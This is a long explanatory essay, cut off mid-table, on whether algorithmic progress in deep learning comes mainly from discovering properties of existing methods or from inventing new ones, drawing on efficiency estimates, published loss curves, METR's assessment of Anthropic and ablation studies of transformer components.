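# Does algorithmic progress in deep learning come mainly from discovering properties of existing methods?

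## What counts as discovering a property and what counts as inventing a method

Algorithmic progress in deep learning lets a developer use newer techniques to train a more capable system with the same amount of computation, or an equally capable one with less. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an opinion piece in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, with very wide error bars. The source of this reduction is disputed. Researchers may mostly be discovering properties of their existing methods, such as how large to make a model, how fast to let it learn, what text to give it and how to phrase questions to it, or they may mostly be inventing new methods. Whether discovered properties account for most of the progress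 depends partly on how discovery and invention are defined, because a new training recipe usually changes the settings, the data and the components at once.

### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a large mathematical function that passes its input through layers of simple connected units. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define its parameters as the numbers that it learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between units. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is its average error over n tokens:

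L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(correct token | preceding text)

A model that always assigns the correct token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that always assigns it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Some papers call this loss log-perplexity.

The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into new weights. In its simplest form, gradient descent, the rule for each weight w is

new w = w − ηg

where g, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows, and η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the step. A procedure called backpropagation works out g for every weight in every layer. It was already more than 30 years old, MIT Technology Review noted, when deep learning had come to dominate AI. Later optimisers such as Adam replace g with running averages of past gradients and scale the step separately for each weight. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's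 own computations: which layers it has, what each one calculates and how they connect.

Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer chooses before training starts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models trained on it, lists those for its 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each update used a batch of about 4.2 million tokens, in sequences of 2,048, so training on 500 billion tokens took roughly 119,000 updates. The learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 1% of updates, then fell along a cosine curve to 0.000012. A developer could change any of these numbers and still be using the same architecture and optimiser.

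A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run's compute is the total number of FLOPs it uses. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training text, estimates this total with the standard approximation 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and four to calculate the corrections. By this formula, training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Because the formula multiplies N by D, the same amount of compute can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more.

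Most of this compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, when the model first learns to predict a huge and varied body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by training it on worked examples or rewarding answers that people prefer or a program can check. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

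### Findings, inventions and implementation gains

A gain is a finding if the earlier method could have produced it with no change except to its settings, size, data or prompts. It is an invention if it needs a computation or an update rule that the earlier method did not contain. It is an implementation gain if the same or equivalent mathematics only runs faster. In the update rule above, a better value of η is a finding, Adam's running averages are an invention, and a program that computes the same g in half the time is an implementation gain.

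Compute-optimal sizing, which means matching a model's size to the amount of text it is trained on, is a finding. Developers learned in 2022 that they had been making language models too large for their data, and that the same architecture did better when it was smaller and trained on more text. The transformer, the architecture behind most current models, is an invention, because no choice of settings turns the LSTM, the design it displaced, into a transformer. The transformer's attention mechanism lets the network draw directly on any earlier token, whereas an LSTM processes one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. FlashAttention, which computes ordinary attention in an order that moves less data through the chip's memory, is an implementation gain. According to Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), it made some training setups about three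 times faster in wall-clock time and sped up others by less.

Any study that counts operations misses this kind of speed-up. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do machine-learning research, scores training FLOPs separately because the count does not depend on the hardware or on how fast the code runs. Studies that measure hours or dollars include implementation gains and can count them twice. Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips, drops from using 60% of their peak speed to 40%, and then gets back to 60% through clever programming. The engineers have achieved a 1.5-fold gain, but an outside observer who has already credited the company with all its new chips should not count that gain again as algorithmic progress.

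Published estimates rarely separate discovered properties from invented methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" for the architecture, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the split of compute between parameters and data, so the transformer and compute-optimal sizing both count as algorithmic changes. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the training text from the "model recipe", but the recipe includes hyperparameters as well as new components. Byrnes sorts progress into five groups: the core learning algorithm, techniques for handling long texts, hardware-specific optimisations, data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that are hard to measure as efficiency gains. The first group includes both the transformer and its settings. A large figure for "algorithms" in any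 of these schemes therefore doesn't show how much invention took place.

### Cases that are hard to sort

Many new methods come from discovering a property of existing ones. For example, researchers noticed that gradients can explode or vanish as they pass through the layers of very deep networks. If a developer responds with smaller initial weights or a lower learning rate, any resulting improvement is a finding. If the developer instead adds a normalisation layer, which rescales the signals inside the network, any improvement is an invention because the layer is a new computation, even if the observation led directly to it. The classification depends on what is needed to obtain a gain, not on what inspired it. This choice counts somewhat against the thesis, since a field could advance by carefully studying its own methods and still owe most of its measured gains to inventions.

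Recombination also makes it hard to say what counts as an invention. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) treats each year's conference papers as a population whose members inherit traits from earlier work. For example, the activation function ReLU spreads over the years while an older one, tanh, dies out. On this view, a new recipe is largely a new mixture of old parts, and whether it contains an invention depends on the recipe it is compared with. If the baseline uses tanh, the switch to ReLU counts as an invention even if ReLU has been in the literature for years.

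The distinction between discovery and invention looks even less clear when the components are already catalogued. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes AI systems that propose better training recipes from a library of 40 known mechanisms. The systems may combine any number of mechanisms, pick numerical values within set ranges and suggest new variants of some options, while model size, data and training budget stay fixed. For such a system, adding a component is nearly the same as changing a learning rate. Classifying a change by what the baseline contained keeps the categories usable, but it counts some routine borrowing as invention.

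When a program searches for better settings, the program is a new method, but the gain from the settings it finds counts as a discovery. Kaznatcheev and Kording recount that researchers once chose learning rates and layer sizes by hand, and that hyperparameter optimisers later took over the job. A person could have typed in the learning rate an optimiser finds, so the optimiser changed only the effort needed to find it.

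Data improvements are the hardest to classify, partly because their effects are large. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs by the chip company Nvidia that trained models of the same size on equal amounts of text from different collections. The average score on ten tasks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the collection, a larger difference than the paper's own new architectural component produced. Because the training algorithm was the same throughout, the gain counts as a discovery. Yet making the better collection may take considerable ingenuity. The paper suggests that the best one did well because its makers had rewritten the same knowledge in varied forms, a practice based on an earlier discovery about when models can retrieve what they have read. Other curators train a separate classifier to pick out useful text. Both practices are inventions in data engineering, though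 they change only the model's input.

Sometimes discovery and invention cannot be separated. Reinforcement learning on language models needed new algorithms, but Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* describes the technique's success as substantially a data breakthrough too, because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward on their first attempts and could learn from it.

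On a narrow reading, the thesis covers only findings about the training algorithm, such as what settings to use, how large to make the model and how much text to use for a given size. On a broad reading, it also covers better data and better ways of using trained models, such as prompts or longer reasoning. Ho thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because better data may account for most of what the term covers. Someone who agrees could consistently accept the thesis on the broad reading and reject it on the narrow one.

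### Two informal accounts

*Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, by the prominent deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy, discusses AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012. Karpathy holds that its architecture and training algorithm would have been "extremely recognizable" to Yann LeCun in 1989, when LeCun was training networks to read digits. He credits the leap largely to thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, wrote the software for programming graphics chips, and built the image search engine and the crowd-work service that supplied and cleaned the labels. In his account, AlexNet's creators did the "final assembly". He calls the small, unseen improvements the "dark matter" of progress, and finds it hard to name any single step that would have brought AlexNet ten years earlier. One reply compares this to the steam engine. James Watt's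 improved design leaked pressure until John Wilkinson's technique for boring cannon produced cylinders that fitted.

The essay makes a good case that a shortage of new ideas was not what held the field back, but it gives less support to the thesis that progress comes mainly from findings about existing methods. Running an old method on a far bigger computer is growth in compute, which any measure of algorithmic progress should exclude. "Recognizable" is also a weaker standard than "unchanged", since AlexNet used ReLU units and dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, and the 1989 network had neither. Millidge similarly says that between 2022 and 2024 core architectures and training methods stayed essentially the same while models and datasets grew and data quality rose, although by 2025 large laboratories had begun to adopt bigger changes to attention and the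 optimiser.

John Wentworth's *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* compares progress in deep learning with speedups in ordinary programming. In May 2020, OpenAI reported that training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less compute than in 2012. This surprised many people but not Wentworth, who had once made a biochemical simulation run about a hundred times faster by spending three days rewriting it in C. In another case, a translation routine in a widely used software library went through some 900 million word pairs and checked 100,000 sentence pairs for each. Starting with the sentences instead reduced the work from 90 trillion operations to about 10 million. Programmers call this a big-O improvement because it changes how the work grows with the size of the problem. In Wentworth's experience, such improvements make programs a thousand or more times faster when they help at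 all. Deep learning had seen no big-O improvements in the preceding decade, so a factor of 44 looked normal to Wentworth.

All the main stories, however, describe implementation gains, where a program gets the same answer faster. OpenAI's figure counts the operations needed to reach a given accuracy with any network, so rewriting a program in C would not change it. The stories make it plausible that people leave large savings unmade for years, but we can't tell from them whether the 44-fold saving came from better settings or from new components.

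One reader asked whether the argument applied to AI, since people usually complain that cheap hardware has made programmers careless and software slower. The same reader suggested that algorithms and compute are one category, because an algorithm is a way of exploiting compute. That description fits FlashAttention, whose advantage depends on how chips store data, better than it fits compute-optimal sizing. Another reader asked whether hardware explained 11 of the 44, since Moore's law would have cut costs by a factor of 11 over the period. It does not, because cheaper chips lower the price of each operation without changing the number of operations.

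### Why the distinction matters for forecasting

Findings and inventions may differ in what they cost, how predictably they arrive and how easily machines can take over the search for them. Someone comparing learning rates or text collections has a list of things to try and a score to rank them by. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training text look like ones automated researchers could find simply by running the comparisons. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, estimated that each further 1% improvement in a public contest to train a small language model quickly costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Based on preliminary runs, it estimated that people become more cost-effective than AI agents at a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. Findings can also be expensive. Byrnes suggests that the error in model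 sizing lasted until 2022 partly because exposing it took a series of massive training runs. Inventions may also matter in a way that efficiency figures don't measure. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of model improvements was to make larger amounts of compute usable. If they are right, a forecaster who extrapolates from better settings alone could overlook the scale at which existing methods stop working.

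## How algorithmic progress is measured and how large it is

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a saving in compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new recipe is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old one. The gain is f(C) if the new recipe performs as well with compute C/f(C) as the old one does with compute C. Performance can mean loss, accuracy on a set of images or a score on a group of tests, and the choice can change the measured gain a great deal.

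### A worked example

Developers often describe a recipe's loss with a scaling law of the form

L = E + kC^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are constants fitted to a series of training runs. Suppose that α is 0.05 and the floor is 1.70. With 10²¹ FLOPs the old recipe reaches a loss of 2.70 and the new one 2.60, so the new recipe has cut the part above the floor from 1.00 to 0.90. Dividing its compute by f multiplies that part by f^0.05, and the two recipes match when 0.90 × f^0.05 = 1.00. This gives f = (1/0.90)²⁰, or about 8.2. The new recipe can do with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs what the old one did with 10²¹.

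A fall of less than 4% in the loss is therefore equivalent to an eightfold reduction in compute. If α were 0.10, the same fall would be equivalent to only a 2.9-fold reduction, so converting a change in loss into a compute saving requires knowing how steeply loss falls as compute grows. The example also assumes that both recipes have the same α. If the new recipe has the steeper curve, f grows with C, as it does when a transformer replaces an LSTM.

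In the Epoch AI essay, Ho multiplies actual compute by this gain and calls the result "effective compute". In the example, 10²¹ FLOPs used on the new recipe amount to 8.2 × 10²¹ effective FLOPs. A forecaster can then split the growth in capability into growth in actual compute and growth in the multiplier.

### Estimates from vision and language

The 44-fold saving for AlexNet, which Wentworth found unremarkable, comes from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). AlexNet had put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from public code until each matched that accuracy, then calculated the training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed. EfficientNet, from 2019,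 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had therefore halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. Progress in translation was faster, with a transformer surpassing an earlier kind of network after three years using 61 times less compute.

This method uses real training runs and needs no statistical model. Because the networks were all trained on the same ImageNet photographs, better data can't explain much of the 44-fold reduction in compute. But the target accuracy, set by AlexNet, was low by the standards of 2019, and the method doesn't measure the reduction at higher accuracies.

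Retraining every important model soon becomes too expensive, so later researchers worked from published results. In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a scaling law to ImageNet results from many papers and allowed the effectiveness of compute and data to change over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They also estimated that better algorithms had contributed about as much as growth in compute to progress in image recognition.

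Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues extended the approach to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on test passages from Wikipedia and from a much-used newspaper collection. In simplified form, their model is

L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

where N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. The rates a and b describe how quickly each parameter and each token becomes more useful as time passes. Fitting them to the data gave a halving of the required compute about every eight months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months. At the fast end of that interval the requirement falls about fivefold each year, and at the slow end it falls by about 45%.

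Small changes in the halving time produce very different total gains. Drawing on this work, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000 times, which corresponds to a halving about every nine months. A halving every eight months would give a gain of more than 90,000 times over the same eleven years.

The form of the equation also affects which gains count as algorithmic. Since N and D enter separately, the equation already accounts for how a developer divided compute between a larger model and more text. A better division lowers the predicted loss without changing a or b. In an equation with only total compute, the same finding would show up as progress over time. So two analysts could disagree about the size of algorithmic progress partly because only one of them counts compute-optimal sizing, one of the best-known findings in the field.

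### Selection effects

Analysts who fit such an equation usually assume that all developers have equally good recipes at any given date. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) challenges this assumption, because some developers have better recipes than others, and the quality of a developer's recipe may affect how much compute the developer decides to use.

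If developers with good training recipes also use the most compute, large models will outperform others from the same year partly because of their recipes. The regression attributes the whole advantage to compute, so it overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. The error reverses if developers with weak recipes compensate by using more compute. Large models then perform poorly for their size, so the regression underestimates the effect of compute and attributes to algorithmic progress some of the improvement that came from using more compute.

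The bias could therefore run in either direction, and it could be large. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate, and calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". At that rate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 would then be less than fourfold, leaving very little progress to divide between findings and inventions. This is an extreme case, but the statistical interval of around 5 to 14 months does not cover it, because the interval describes uncertainty within the model and Whitfill objects to the model itself.

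### Estimates from stitched benchmark scores

More recent work replaces loss with scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Any single test is useful for only a few years, until the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many tests. It assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and predicts a model's score on a test from the difference between the two. This puts models on the same scale even if they have no test in common, provided that results from other models connect their tests.

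In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 points in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a rise of roughly 13 points a year. This rate includes any gains from growth in compute. To isolate algorithmic progress, an analyst picks a score on the index and records how much compute successive models needed to reach it.

Such lines often rest on a handful of models, and Ho found that they occasionally imply absurd rates, including one of 30,000 times a year. A line's slope also depends heavily on which model it starts from. The first model to reach a given level may have used far more compute than the best recipes of its day required, as many observers believe of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. A line that begins with such a model falls steeply as soon as more careful developers catch up. It measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls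 after somebody first reaches it, not how quickly the most efficient recipe improves, which is closer to what the thesis is about.

One comparison avoids some of these problems by holding compute fixed. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Ho uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models to estimate an improvement of two to five times a year, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times over the five years. Some of this may reflect training aimed at MMLU-style questions, which improves performance less on other tasks.

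The estimates Ho collected for annual improvement range from about 1.1 to 300 times. His own best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, and he puts 80% probability on the range from 2 to 50. The case for "several times a year" is that quite different methods keep producing figures of that order. These methods share weaknesses, though, because outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer used, and almost no information is public about compute used in post-training.

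### What OpenAI's loss curve shows

In November 2026 the leading laboratories began to publish pretraining losses, which they had long kept secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress, partly so that they could agree on limits. OpenAI evaluated 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a valuable research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

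The table gives some of the values. The two earliest OpenAI figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a reading of the two companies' charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | GPT-3.5: 0.99; GPT-4: 0.91 | Claude 1: 0.313 |
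| 2024 | GPT-4o: 0.904 | Claude 3 Opus: 0.295; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.279 |
| First half of 2025 | GPT-4.5: 0.876; o3: 0.902 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 0.279 |
| November 2026, released | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2: 0.237 |
| November 2026, unreleased | internal model: 0.732 | internal model: 0.225 |

The companies used different text, so the figures can be compared within a column but not between columns. On OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.904 to 0.761 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%.

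Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's values, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's analyses, the ratio is between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The later line is also based on less than a year of models.

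Part of the contrast could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published losses correct for this. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's total loss on it is 910, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens and the next model predicts the file equally well, its loss per token rises to 0.96. An uncorrected change of this kind would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the acceleration in 2026 look sharper than it was.

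OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Another possible distortion is that newer models train on more code and so do especially well on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov related the ECI scores of 19 openly available reasoning models to the losses of their base models, and got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a miscellaneous collection. This is some evidence against the code explanation, though OpenAI's models might behave differently.

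gw (2026), a LessWrong commenter, accepts the numbers but disputes what they imply, arguing in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's models benefited from delayed research and a larger compute budget at the same time. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply everything its researchers had learned in the meantime and then run several larger training runs in quick succession on chips it already had. Outsiders usually estimate that the very largest runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time.

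gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that it is the hypothesis to beat, and it fits the timing well. On this account the steep line shows when OpenAI put its discoveries to use, and says little about when its researchers made them. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year. That is nearly double the slope before the break and about a quarter of the slope after it.

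### The missing compute figures

Whichever reading is right, OpenAI's curve does not give a compute-equivalent gain, because it plots loss against release dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the disclosure but wanted the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, and according to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 has a similar loss. This would mean OpenAI's recipe had improved a great deal if GPT-5.5 took much less compute to train, but hardly at all if the two runs used the same amount.

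The gain credited to the better recipe depends on how much more compute the later run used. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss on OpenAI's code by 0.06. The fall from 0.904 to 0.761 would then equal a 240-fold increase in effective compute. The recipe would account for a factor of 24 if the later run used ten times as much actual compute as the earlier one, but only 2.4 if it used a hundred times as much.

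Anthropic has disclosed slightly more. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, and many used far less. It also reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, so much so that a model's loss is a much better guide to its abilities than its total training compute. McCandlish's upper limit on compute makes a large algorithmic contribution more plausible, but nobody outside the company can calculate the gain without figures for the earlier models.

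The limit applies to single training runs, and Kaplan stresses that Anthropic still needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses compute to generate better text and then trains a model on that text, the final run looks more efficient, but some of the compute has only moved to an earlier stage. A study that counts only the final run's FLOPs will report all of the improvement as algorithmic progress.

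Anthropic's loss declined more steadily than OpenAI's. The values in 机器之心's report imply that it fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. From Mythos Preview in April 2026, which had a loss of 0.250, to the unreleased model of November, it fell by about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast. Ending the calculation with an unreleased model probably overstates the recent rate somewhat, because the earlier models had all been prepared for release. According to Techkoll, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been so flat beforehand.

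### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team measured progress mainly by AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

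Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it tentatively credited about 80% of the current speed-up to AI systems that help with the research. The judgement about compute matters most here because METR's evaluators had seen training figures that outsiders lack. It suggests that algorithmic progress at Anthropic, in the broad sense that includes data and post-training, accelerated.

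nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's scores showed no such change at the time but made a similar jump in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have reached the same improvement a year later. This would still be algorithmic progress at Anthropic, though for the field as a whole it would be the spread of a technique that already existed. METR itself thought that factors other than AI assistance had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

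The two kinds of measure also differ for 2026, when OpenAI's loss shows a break that appears in neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index. According to Techkoll, a METR research note of 5 December gives a possible reason. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason before answering, and improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the base model's loss. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, a capability index could rise smoothly through both periods. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025 looks slow when measured by loss and rapid when measured by benchmarks, so a rate of algorithmic progress should be reported with the measure used.

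### Why these figures are residuals

To estimate algorithmic progress, an analyst works out how much improvement the growth in compute should have produced and credits the rest to algorithms. In the 1950s the economist Robert Solow similarly calculated how much of the growth in American output came from additional workers and machines, and attributed the remainder to technical change. Another economist, Moses Abramovitz, called such a remainder a measure of our ignorance.

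These methods don't break the remainder down by cause. In the worked example, the loss fell from 2.70 to 2.60 at equal compute, and the gain was 8.2. A better learning rate, a new kind of layer or cleaner text could each have produced that fall, and the calculation would have been the same. In the equation for language models, a and b include the effects of everything that changed from year to year except the numbers of parameters and tokens. Even Hernandez and Brown's retraining experiment, which largely rules out data as a cause, compares whole networks that differ in both their components and their settings.

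The size of the remainder is only weak evidence of what it consists of. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times more efficient, yet the two models share much of their design. Ho takes this as evidence that most of the gain came from better data and a few inventions that become more valuable with scale. It could equally be a reason to doubt the tenfold figure. Either way, a long series of separate inventions, each with a modest efficiency gain, seems a poor explanation.

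People who write about OpenAI's curve explain the gains according to their own expectations. overfeed.news quotes Pachocki's remark that a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he considers the recent gains deep. gw attributes them to two years of "mundane" research. Raschka expects some of the gains from pretraining to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training text, and those gains would count as findings on the broad reading. All three are interpreting the same 13 points, and no statistical analysis of those points could show which explanation is correct.

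Researchers at AI labs have records that could settle the question, because they know what each recipe changed and often how much each change helped. METR saw some of this material at Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

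## What each change to the language-model recipe contributed

Researchers can find out what makes up the remainder by retraining a modern language model without one component of its recipe and measuring how much more compute it needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the main changes to language models between 2012 and 2023, a period for which the statistical model by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They estimate that most of the gain comes from one invention, the transformer, and one finding, compute-optimal sizing. Both save far more compute in large models than in small ones, so the estimate depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models.

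### Removing one component at a time

For their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and retrained the model on 20 tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant, so that an older component would not do badly just because the learning rate suited the newer one. Then they compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. A model with that loss is very weak, since it gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 0.5%.

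| Newer choice | Older choice | Saving in compute | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer | Normalising after it | 1.87 times | Invention, though arguable |
| AdamW optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times | Invention |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 times | Invention |
| SwiGLU activation function | GELU activation function | 1.17 times | Invention |
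| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 times | Invention |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 times | Finding |

A position encoding marks each token's position in the text, which attention alone does not account for. RMSNorm is a simpler version of LayerNorm, the older normalisation layer. The top row is hard to classify because the original transformer already normalised its signals and developers only moved the operation. It counts here as an invention because no setting of the original recipe produces the new order of computation.

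No single change doubled efficiency, and the one clear finding, the learning-rate schedule, had little effect. This is only weak evidence against the importance of findings in general, because the experiment compares named, published components and retunes the learning rate for each. A developer in 2017 may have wasted a lot of compute on a badly chosen learning rate, but the experiment can't capture that waste because it tunes the old recipe as carefully as the new one.

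Some changes are hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, they settled on a twofold saving. They estimated savings of 1.68 times from better tokenizers and up to 3 times from better data, but considered both figures too uncertain to include in their main total. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts the tokenizer figure in particular. It seems to come from an extreme case in which a tokenizer built only on English text had to handle many languages.

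### Why the separate gains overstate the total

If the gains were independent, they would multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building an early-style transformer, reverting the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. Based on the product of the gains from separate ablations, the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but the measured figure was 1.33. Between an LSTM and the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains is 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9. The step from the LSTM to the early-style transformer contributes a factor of about six to both figures, so nearly all of the shortfall arises among the four later changes.

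Gundlach and colleagues explain this by comparing a language model to a car. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Suppose two components double a model's efficiency when used together and do nothing when used alone. Removing either one halves the efficiency, so each ablation shows a twofold gain. Multiplying the two results gives a fourfold gain, but the true combined gain is only twofold. Parts that developers have adapted to one another will all look valuable when they are removed one at a time.

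Adding components to an old recipe can give different results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) added LayerNorm, rotary encoding and FlashAttention to small models based on GPT-2. In the smaller of the two models, the separate gains were 1.84, 1.87 and 1.06. These multiply to 3.65, and the measured gain from all three together was 3.48, so the components behaved almost independently.

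The size of the shortfall Gundlach found also depends on whether the gains are measured from fitted curves or individual training runs. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual runs give 2.7 for the four later changes, not far below the predicted 3.55, and 5.9 for the whole step from the LSTM. It therefore seems safe to say that multiplying published gains exaggerates progress, but the amount is less certain.

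### Training the recipes at many sizes

A loss of 5.3 is far from the losses that developers care about, so Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether the gains change with scale. They trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers on C4, a large collection of web text. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. For each recipe, they tried eight learning rates at eleven widths and fitted a rule for how the best learning rate changes as the model grows. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, enough to pass its most efficient point.

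They then took the lowest loss each recipe reached at each amount of compute, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the remainder.

| Recipe | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
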